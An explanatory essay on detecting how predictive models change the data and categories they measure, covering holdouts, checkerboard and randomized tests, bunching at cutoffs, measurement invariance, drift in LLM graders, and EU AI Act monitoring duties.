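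A holdout also provides data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin, which makes the condition less likely. If researchers retrained the score on women whose doctors had used it, the new score would underestimate the danger to women like those who took aspirin. In a holdout, doctors make this decision without a score.

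Some women in the holdout miss out on aspirin that would have helped them, but if the holdout is too small, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues looked for the holdout size that would lead to the fewest cases overall. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, they estimated 10,271 women out of 400,000, or 2.6 percent (90 percent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which made fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size doesn't seem to matter much.

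By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the smaller holdout would lead to 15 to 30 cases that the score would have prevented, which is a real harm but a small part of the total. The estimate is only illustrative, because the researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more patients.

Choosing who goes without a score is also an ethical problem. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that having no score tends to be most dangerous in the same cases where an inaccurate score is most dangerous. Asking for volunteers avoids some objections, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a score trained on them could harm everyone else. The paper suggests that randomizing whole groups of patients may be easier to defend than randomizing individuals.

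For looping effects, the most serious weakness of a holdout is contamination. Even if the district withholds Dana's score, Dana's teachers still know what they have learned from years of using the model. Suppose they start helping any pupil with more than twenty absences, and the holdout's rate falls from 60 percent to 50. The district will then measure an effect of 10 points, although the rate would still be 60 percent if the model had never existed.

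Holding out whole schools would reduce this problem, but not if everybody already knows the category. A clinic can decide not to screen some patients for ADHD, but those patients have still seen the videos and may have diagnosed themselves. A holdout therefore measures only what a score adds for people who already know the category, not how the category itself has affected them.

### Checkerboard detection

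*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces checkerboard detection, a three-stage test designed specifically for drift that a model has caused.

In the first stage, decisions follow a fixed pattern instead of the model. Suppose an online lender approves everyone above a certain income and refuses everyone below it for 1,000 applications, then does the reverse for the next 1,000, and keeps alternating. The lender makes these decisions without considering whether an applicant is likely to repay, so many of them are wrong.

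The second stage measures density, or how common a kind of case is. Within each period, the analyst compares the first 100 applications with the last 100. If approving sound borrowers encourages similar people to apply, sound borrowers should make up a growing share of the approved group, whichever side of the line the lender is approving. An outside trend, such as rising incomes, wouldn't normally switch sides whenever the labels do.

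In the third stage, the analyst collects these changes from all periods and tests whether density changed differently for cases the pattern had labelled correctly than for cases it had labelled incorrectly. A statistically significant difference counts as a detection.

In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test usually detected strong feedback but often missed weak feedback. When there was no feedback, it falsely detected some in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but they had set the significance threshold at 1 percent, so the higher false-positive rates exceed what the test should produce. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only 50 runs.

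The test worked well under most outside changes. It was less reliable when sudden changes came more often than the labels alternated, and it could also give a wrong result if a group of cases happened to drift across the line in the middle of a period.

The test works less well alongside a real model. It detected noticeably less when a simple model handled just a quarter of the cases, because the model soon pushed the data into a stable state. A test for drift can find a loop only while the loop is still changing the data. In the earlier video example, the platform's prediction settles at 0.8 hours, twice what people would watch if it predicted zero. After that there is no drift to detect, although the platform is still responsible for half the viewing.

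Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two ordinary monitors. ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than the checkerboard, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside change. DDM, which is triggered by rising errors, never detected the feedback, because the feedback made the model more accurate.

The researchers found no real dataset with known model-caused drift, so all of this evidence comes from existing data on water quality, loans and credit card fraud to which they added artificial feedback. The test was nearly perfect on the water and loan data except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172 percent of transactions were fraudulent.

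### Random predictions

Gower-Winter and Krempl, two of the same researchers, have since developed a simpler test in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026). Before anyone has trained a model, they assign each person one of two predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ. This tests for a direct effect on a person's outcome, whereas the checkerboard tests for a change in who turns up later.

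They also calculate how many people the test needs. If s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

people, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. To detect a difference between 60 and 40 percent, N is 48. To detect a difference between 60 and 58 percent, it is about 4,600. Even these numbers are too low in practice. The formula puts the expected result exactly at the threshold, so the test would find the effect only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, each group has to be about twice as large.

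Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. If a hospital can ethically give only 200 patients a random prediction, it may be unable to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

They tried the test on real records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had shown some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. False alarms were rare, as no more than about 4 percent of samples from the women's section gave significant results. The test can therefore work on real data, but this trial involved the low-stakes placement of items on a web page rather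 than predictions about people.

The test can also miss large effects that cancel out, such as when the "at risk" label kept 20 pupils in school and drove 20 others out. To detect these effects, the district would have to compare similar pupils, for instance those with low marks, which would require more pupils.

### Estimates from successive models

An institution that can't run an experiment may still be able to estimate feedback from its old models. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough if nothing else has changed. In the video example, retraining gives predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.7 hours. With no penalty on large predictions, each change is the previous change multiplied by the feedback, so the feedback is

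(0.7 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5.

The platform can then calculate that people would watch 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 hours if it predicted zero hours. It can also calculate the limit of 0.8 hours without waiting for the predictions to reach it.

But suppose a popular film about jazz comes out just before the last retraining and adds 0.1 hours of viewing. The third prediction is now 0.8, and the estimate becomes

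(0.8 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.0.

The feedback is in fact still 0.5, so the predictions will settle at 0.8 if the film's influence fades and at 1.0 if it lasts. With feedback of 1.0, no prediction would be stable, and the platform would expect viewing to rise by 0.2 hours at every retraining.

A fourth model would help. If the film's influence lasts, the next prediction is 0.9 and the estimate returns to 0.5. If the influence disappears at once, the next prediction is 0.8 again and the estimate drops to 0. Either way, the estimate has fluctuated, which should make the platform suspicious. A steady trend is harder to spot. If interest in jazz grows by 0.1 hours every round, the estimates approach 1.0 and stay there.

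Random error becomes a bigger problem as the predictions settle, because the method is then dividing one small difference by another. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate confidence intervals when a model changes its own data. These intervals can show how much uncertainty comes from limited data, but a narrow interval around 1.0 would still be wrong if a film, rather than the model, had caused the shift.

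### Bunching just past a cutoff

When people know where a cutoff is, their responses may be visible in a single year's scores, as in the lending example, where borrowers clustered at 620. A bunching test compares the number of people on each side of the cutoff with the smooth pattern we would otherwise expect.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a data shift of this kind in Colombia. In the 1990s the government began sending interviewers to people's homes and giving each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Families in towns and cities qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula for the score. Records covering about 18 million people show that, from 1998 onwards, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and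 this gap grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from separate household surveys, where nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no jump. This makes it unlikely that a change in the economy or a quirk of the formula was responsible.

They also searched for families in the same place and month who had given almost identical answers, and identified about 415,000 people with highly suspicious similarities. Of these people, 97 percent were below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the theory that politicians were lowering scores to win votes.

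A bunching test can show that somebody responded to a cutoff, but not who. Much of the other evidence suggests that officials changed the answers, but a researcher who saw only the jump might think that families had hidden their possessions. Bunching also makes it unreliable to compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as pupils with scores of 51 and 49. If some pupils or their teachers can move a score across the line, the two groups are no longer alike.

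*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a much weaker response in an experiment run with Indonesia's government. The experiment used the government's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households, which helped decide who would get aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census form asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, while elsewhere it asked about the number of rooms instead.

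About six months later, in a survey unrelated to aid, households in the television provinces were 15 percent less likely to report owning a television. But shops in those provinces had not sold fewer televisions, and the researchers estimate that at least 96 percent of the difference came from what people reported rather than from what they owned. A year later the difference had disappeared. Questions about rooms, toilets and mobile phone SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported.

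The two studies are compatible, because Indonesia kept its formula secret and asked about dozens of things. A household could guess that a television might count against it, but not by how much, and it didn't know what cutoff to aim for. The Indonesian result also shows the value of records that don't come from the people being classified. Without the sales figures, the researchers might have concluded that the census had stopped people from buying televisions.

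### Monitoring a model that triggers treatment

Hospitals often want to filter out a model's influence so that they can check whether it still works. If a warning of septic shock leads to extra treatment that prevents the shock, the warning can look like a false alarm. One way to avoid this is to check the model only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment. But these patients mostly had low predicted risks, so the model's overall error rate among them can change just because doctors have started to trust it more.

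Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a hospital can still use untreated patients to monitor an algorithm if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would fare without treatment. This is often unrealistic, because doctors notice things that aren't in the records. The second allows for that but requires the resulting bias to stay the same over time.

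Suppose that 30 percent of all patients with a certain score would become seriously ill without extra treatment. Doctors treat those who look worst, so only 24 percent of the untreated patients become ill, which understates the risk by 6 points. If the untreated rate later rises to 34 percent and this bias is still 6 points, the true risk has risen from 30 to 40 percent. The hospital can detect this 10-point rise without knowing the size of the bias. But if the true risk rises by the same amount while doctors become better at spotting the sickest patients, the bias may grow to 16 points. The untreated rate will then still be 24 percent, and the hospital won't notice the rise.

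Feng and colleagues look for such changes with a CUSUM chart, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Small errors in the same direction eventually add up, while random ones tend to cancel out. Their version adjusts the limit as the mix of untreated patients changes.

In simulations, the alarm could be delayed when doctors trusted the model too much. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent, almost no untreated patients remain above that level, and a change that mainly affects high-risk patients takes much longer to detect. Excessive trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

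Retraining also delayed the alarm. After a large simulated change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later if the hospital kept retraining the model. After a smaller change, no alarm came more than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected the model. The correction is good for the model's accuracy, but the hospital may never learn that its patients changed.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model remained well calibrated when they retrained it continually. For changes among patients whom doctors nearly always treat, they suggest warning doctors against relying too heavily on the model or, where it is ethical, randomly withholding its advice for some patients, which amounts to a holdout.

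### Comparing the methods

The methods answer different questions, and an institution may need more than one of them.

| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor | Changes in features, predictions or errors | A steady supply of records | The cause |
| Randomized holdout | The effect of using the model | People without scores, chosen at random | Effects that also reach the holdout |
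| Checkerboard | Feedback that changes which cases appear | Many deliberately wrong predictions | Loops that have settled, rare outcomes |
| Random predictions | The effect of a prediction on its outcome | Permission to assign predictions at random | Small effects, opposite effects that cancel |
| Successive models | The strength of feedback | At least three versions and a steady environment | Outside changes, which it counts as feedback |
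| Bunching test | Responses to a cutoff | A cutoff people know, and everyone's scores | Who responded, and whether conduct changed |
| Monitoring of untreated patients | Outside changes in risk | Untreated patients at every level of risk | The model's own effect |

All of these methods can also mislead if the outcome itself has changed its meaning, for instance if the district starts counting leavers differently.

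A randomized holdout gives the clearest evidence that a model caused a shift, as long as contamination is limited. The checkerboard is useful in fewer settings because few institutions would agree to make thousands of wrong decisions, and nobody has yet shown that the method detects feedback in a real system. Comparing successive models adds no burden, so a platform might do this to decide whether an experiment is worthwhile.

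### How scale helps and hurts

At population scale, it is hard to find people whom a model hasn't affected. If every lender uses the same credit score, a borrower in one lender's holdout group will still be scored when applying to another. Landlords and employers may use the score too. People outside the system, such as recent immigrants with no credit record, are too different from everyone else to serve as a comparison.

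Size also helps an institution detect small effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 59 percent, an institution needs about 38,000 people in each group. No school district has that many pupils with records like Dana's, but a video platform could find that many viewers in minutes. Its holdout could be well under 1 percent of its users, which makes withholding the model easier to justify.

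Large institutions can also release a new model in stages. Suppose the video platform still predicts 0.4 hours in one region while a new version predicts 0.6 in another, and people watch 0.6 and 0.7 hours. The feedback is (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.5. If the jazz film adds 0.1 hours in both regions, people watch 0.7 and 0.8 hours, and the estimate is still 0.5. The film distorted the comparison of successive models because it arrived between two versions, but here it adds the same amount to viewing under both.

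This works only if the regions are otherwise alike, so the platform should choose at random which ones get the new version first. It also needs many regions. The Indonesian census collected data on 92 million people, but the researchers had only 34 provinces to randomize, so anything unusual about a few provinces could have affected the result. The method may also miss effects that take years to develop, because once the last region has switched, no region is left on the old version for comparison.

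Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise institutions to plan, before they first use a model, how they will update it. The same advice applies to detecting the model's effects. A lender can create a holdout five years after it introduces a score, but by then its staff and customers will have learned what kind of borrower the score favours.

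## Detecting a change in what a category means

Suppose an ADHD clinic uses a model to choose which applicants to assess, but exempts a random group of applicants from this screening. Comparing the two groups shows how the model affects who gets a diagnosis. It doesn't show whether the clinic's doctors have changed what they mean by "ADHD", because the same doctors assess both groups.

### Why the logs can look normal

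The clinic can assess 100 people a year, so the model picks the 100 applicants with the highest scores. In the first year, the doctors diagnose ADHD in 80 of them. Over the next five years, applicants start to mention milder lapses of attention, and the doctors start to accept these as symptoms. Each year the clinic retrains the model on the latest diagnoses.

In the fifth year the model again picks 100 people and the doctors again diagnose 80, but in the first year they would have diagnosed only 50 of those 80. The clinic's logs look the same as before because they measure how often the model agrees with the doctors, and the model has learned the doctors' new standard.

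Monitors can miss a problem even when the diagnoses keep their meaning. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that tracked its 22 input features gave no reliable warning. Someone with correct, up-to-date outcomes could still have detected that drop, whereas up-to-date diagnoses in the clinic would not show one.

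The change can also look like an improvement. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) points out that an indicator can stay reliable while the behaviour behind it changes, which may produce a smooth, readable trend. For example, if pupils start to use chatbots for homework, their homework marks may rise steadily while becoming a poorer measure each year of what they can do alone.

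### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a question still measures the same thing. They assume that each answer on a questionnaire comes from a simple formula:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as how inattentive someone is. The loading is how much the answer rises, on average, when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose trait is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad night's sleep. A question has measurement invariance if its intercept and loading are the same in every group or year. People with the same level of the trait will then give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer.

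Suppose people rate their "trouble concentrating" from 0 to 4. The average trait level is 2, the loading is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.0, so the average answer is 1.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. Then people watch many videos about ADHD and start counting ordinary daydreaming as trouble concentrating. The intercept rises to 1.5 and the average answer to 2.5, although nobody has become less attentive. An analyst who still assumed an intercept of 1.0 would calculate an average trait level of (2.5 − 1.0) / 0.5, or 3 instead of 2.

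Researchers can tell this apart from a real increase only if they ask more than one question, because a real increase should raise all the answers in proportion to their loadings. In this example, every intercept starts at 1.0.

| Question | Loading | Average at first | Only the first intercept rises | The trait rises from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble concentrating | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
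| Losing things | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Fidgeting | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Interrupting people | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

To run the test, researchers fit a model that forces the intercepts and loadings to be equal in every year, then check how much worse it fits than one that lets them vary. If a single question causes the poor fit, they can let its intercept change and rely on the other questions, an approach called partial invariance.

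The test can't detect every change in the intercepts. If all four rise, by 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the averages will be exactly those in the last column, although the trait is still 2. No analysis of these averages could distinguish the two cases. This could easily happen in practice, since someone who has come to think of themselves as having ADHD may rate every symptom on the list a little higher.

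### Tests on adolescents' mental health

In *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway*, Nilsen, Stormark and colleagues (2024) tested whether teenagers had changed how they report low mood. They used 560,712 responses to a school survey with six questions about symptoms in the past week, such as sleep problems, hopelessness and worrying too much. Between 2014 and 2019, girls' estimated depression rose by 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on age. Boys' rose by about 0.2, returning to roughly its 2010 level.

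Most of the questions worked the same way throughout. At the same level of depression, 15-year-old girls became slightly more likely to say they worried too much. Boys aged 14 to 16 changed how they answered a question about feeling stiff or tense. Correcting for these changes altered the estimates by only 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Nilsen and colleagues conclude that their results don't support greater openness or the medicalisation of ordinary moods as explanations of the trend. The study makes it unlikely that teenagers reinterpreted one or two of the questions on a large scale. But the researchers acknowledge that the test could miss an equal shift in every question, and a general habit of seeing oneself as unwell might produce such a shift. According to the prevalence inflation hypothesis, labelling ordinary distress can also make people feel worse. The trait itself would then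 increase, so the questionnaire would pass the test even if awareness campaigns had caused the increase.

British studies have found similar results. *A cross-country comparison of temporal change in adolescent mental health problems* found that a common questionnaire about children's difficulties worked the same way over time in Britain and Brazil. British 11-year-olds born in 2000–2002 scored 0.93 points higher on its 40-point scale than those born in 1991–1992 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.13).

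*Investigating the toll of childhood socioeconomic disadvantage on adolescent mental health* compared three British generations and found partial invariance. Symptoms of ADHD, anxiety and low mood were higher in the generation born around 2000 than in the one born in 1970, but behavioural problems were not. The paper doubts that awareness explains the rise, since awareness should have raised reports of behavioural problems too. This argument is weak because awareness campaigns have mostly been about anxiety, depression and ADHD, so they might raise reports of only those symptoms.

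Correcting for a change in meaning can also make a trend steeper. Nilsen and colleagues describe a Finnish study of 15-year-olds from 1994 to 2014 in which the meaning of the question about feeling depressed had changed. When the researchers allowed for this, they found a larger increase in symptoms. Of 20 recent studies of such trends that Nilsen and colleagues reviewed, 11 discussed whether young people had changed how they report symptoms, but only two tested it.

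### Re-judging old cases

If experts may have changed how they apply a category, present-day experts can re-judge the old cases. Doctors at the New York State Psychiatric Institute diagnosed schizophrenia in a much larger share of their patients around 1950 than in the 1930s. In 1974 Judith Kuriansky and colleagues reported that most of this increase disappeared when other psychiatrists re-diagnosed case records from both periods by a single standard. This suggests that the doctors had widened the diagnosis while the patients stayed much the same. But the method depends on what the original doctors chose to write down, and a doctor who already suspects schizophrenia will probably record more signs of it.

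The ADHD clinic could do the same. Suppose its doctors re-diagnose the 200 cases from its first two years, with the dates removed and new cases mixed in. They now diagnose ADHD in 30 people whom the clinic originally didn't diagnose, and don't diagnose it in 6 people whom the clinic did. If the doctors were only being inconsistent, about as many diagnoses should change in each direction.

The clinic can show each doctor some cases twice to measure how inconsistent their labels are. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two people who gave labels such as "annoying" to the writing in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second person also used "annoying" more often in a later batch, for 10.0 percent of items from recent papers, up from 5.6 percent. People's standards can apparently shift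 between two sessions of the same project, although too few repeats changed to confirm it.

The same idea works when the judge is an AI system. Companies often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and an update to the grader can look like a drop in the quality of the answers. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. If its marks on these answers change, the grader has changed. In tests, this method detected a switch to a newer grader in all 60 runs. When the grader was given stricter instructions, the method correctly identified it as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new result, raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed.

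Li's method treats the human marks as fixed. It can show that a grader has moved away from what people thought when the project began, but not whether people's views have changed since then.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, which respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Gary King and colleagues published a well-known example in 2004. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seventy years. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to imaginary people with very little influence. After the researchers corrected for this, Mexico ranked above China.

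The method can compare years as well as countries. A survey might describe Sam, who rereads a page when tired and loses the house keys once a month, and ask how much trouble Sam has concentrating. If the average answer rises from 1.0 to 1.5 in ten years, people are using the scale differently, because the description of Sam hasn't changed. The comparison could reveal a shift in every question at once, which a test of measurement invariance can't. It works only if people judge Sam as they judge themselves and understand the description as people did ten years earlier.

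Vignettes could also have helped explain why the American Indian count rose by 72 percent in the 1970s. Suppose the census office had described a man with one Cherokee grandmother and asked people in 1970 and 1980 to state his race. If many more people had answered "American Indian" in 1980, that would have shown that the category had widened. If the answers had stayed the same, the new members would probably have changed how they saw or presented themselves.

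### Records that people can't easily alter

Researchers can also compare a category with evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the category. For the fugue epidemic, they could have used the records of employers and the army, who had reasons to note men who vanished and came back. If such absences were as common in 1880 as in 1895, doctors had mostly given a new name to something men already did. If they became more common after Tissié's thesis, that would support Hacking's claim that the diagnosis gave unhappy men a recognised way to leave.

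These records have weaknesses too. Once fugue was famous, a sergeant might have noted a soldier's absence more carefully. Modern equivalents, such as hospital admissions for self-harm, also depend on how many beds there are and whom doctors choose to admit. And a record of behaviour can't show what the behaviour meant to the person.

### Dated definitions

A change in what a category means is much easier to detect if each label is stored with the definition in force when someone applied it. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes this for AI systems whose answers reviewers score against an official policy. Each score includes the policy version the reviewer used, so a later analyst doesn't mistake the effect of a new policy for a change in the system.

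A dated record of the definitions of multiple personality would have shown the diagnostic manual's revisions of 1980 and 1994. It would not have shown the growing number of personalities per patient, because therapists passed on the expectation of more personalities through books, courses and conferences. To detect this kind of change, an institution has to keep its training materials and some worked examples as well as its formal criteria.

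### Repeated interviews

None of these methods involves asking people directly what a category means to them. Interviewers could ask a group of classified people the same open questions every year or two: what the label means, when they use it, and what they now do differently because of it. Readers who don't know the year of each transcript could then look for changes in the answers.

Interviews in the 1970s with young people diagnosed as autistic in childhood might have shown that the category was changing before the manuals reflected it. A questionnaire based on psychiatrists' narrow picture of an autistic child would have left out much of what these young people could say about their lives.

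Interviews are slow, and a few dozen people can't represent a country. Being asked about a label every year may make people think about it more, so researchers should add some new participants each time and compare their answers with those of returning participants. People who don't know how a model has classified them can't say what the category means to them. Interviewers can only ask how companies or officials have treated them, and how they explain that treatment.

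### Correction or loss of meaning

Suppose the clinic finds, by one or more of these methods, that "ADHD" now covers 30 people it would once have turned away. The doctors may have lowered their standards, or they may have learned to recognise a condition they used to overlook, particularly in women. Either change would produce the same result when doctors re-judge old cases. Following the 30 people to see whether treatment helps them would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. A stimulant may help people concentrate whether or not they have a disorder, so the clinic would still have to decide what the diagnosis is for.

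Each method also has to assume that something has stayed the same. In the questionnaire example, one answer rose and three didn't, probably because the first question changed. The data would look the same if the trait had risen by 1 and the other three intercepts had fallen by just enough to hide it, but researchers reject this explanation because it requires three coincidences. Re-judging assumes that old records are complete enough, and vignettes assume that people still read the story the same way. Using two methods with different assumptions helps, because both would have to fail in the same direction to give the same wrong answer.

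### Who has to look?

A company whose logs look normal has little reason to pay for any of this. Even ordinary monitoring has little evidence behind it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those evaluated it on a system in real use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

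The European Union's AI Act will require some monitoring of systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring and several decisions in education, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's rule on feedback loops, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence later inputs. It is unclear whether this covers a lender that retrains its model once a year and then releases a new version. A prediction can also change people without being biased, as Dana's score did when it led to tutoring.

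Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and inconsistencies that arise from their interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts feedback loops among the causes of shifts in a model's data, so a regulator could argue that this broader duty covers feedback loops even in models that don't keep learning.

The Act's rule on training data comes closest to addressing changes in what a category means. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The ADHD model's developer might therefore have to record which criteria the doctors used. But because the rule is about preparing data, it may not require anyone to recheck the assumption if the doctors' standards change while the model stays the same.

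Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to monitor a system after release by collecting data on its performance throughout its life and checking that it still complies with the Act. The clinic's model would probably pass this check, since it agrees with the doctors as often as before.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

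| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 10 and 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

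The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the article has applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect for now because the requirements that providers are supposed to check against don't apply yet.

Systems already on the market before the requirements start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption doesn't cover systems meant for public authorities. It leaves a large gap for looping effects, because a category's meaning can change while the system's design stays the same.

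None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to find out whether a classification has changed how people see themselves. Providers will have to report serious incidents, but the European Commission's *Recital 155* page describes these as events such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider could include interviews in its monitoring plan, and the Commission could suggest them in its template.

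Video feeds mostly fall outside the high-risk list. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. The 2026 regulation makes those assessments the starting point for checking AI built into such platforms. A platform may therefore have to study whether its feed makes teenagers anxious, but it has to study whether the feed has changed who they think they are only if that change also poses one of the risks the law covers.
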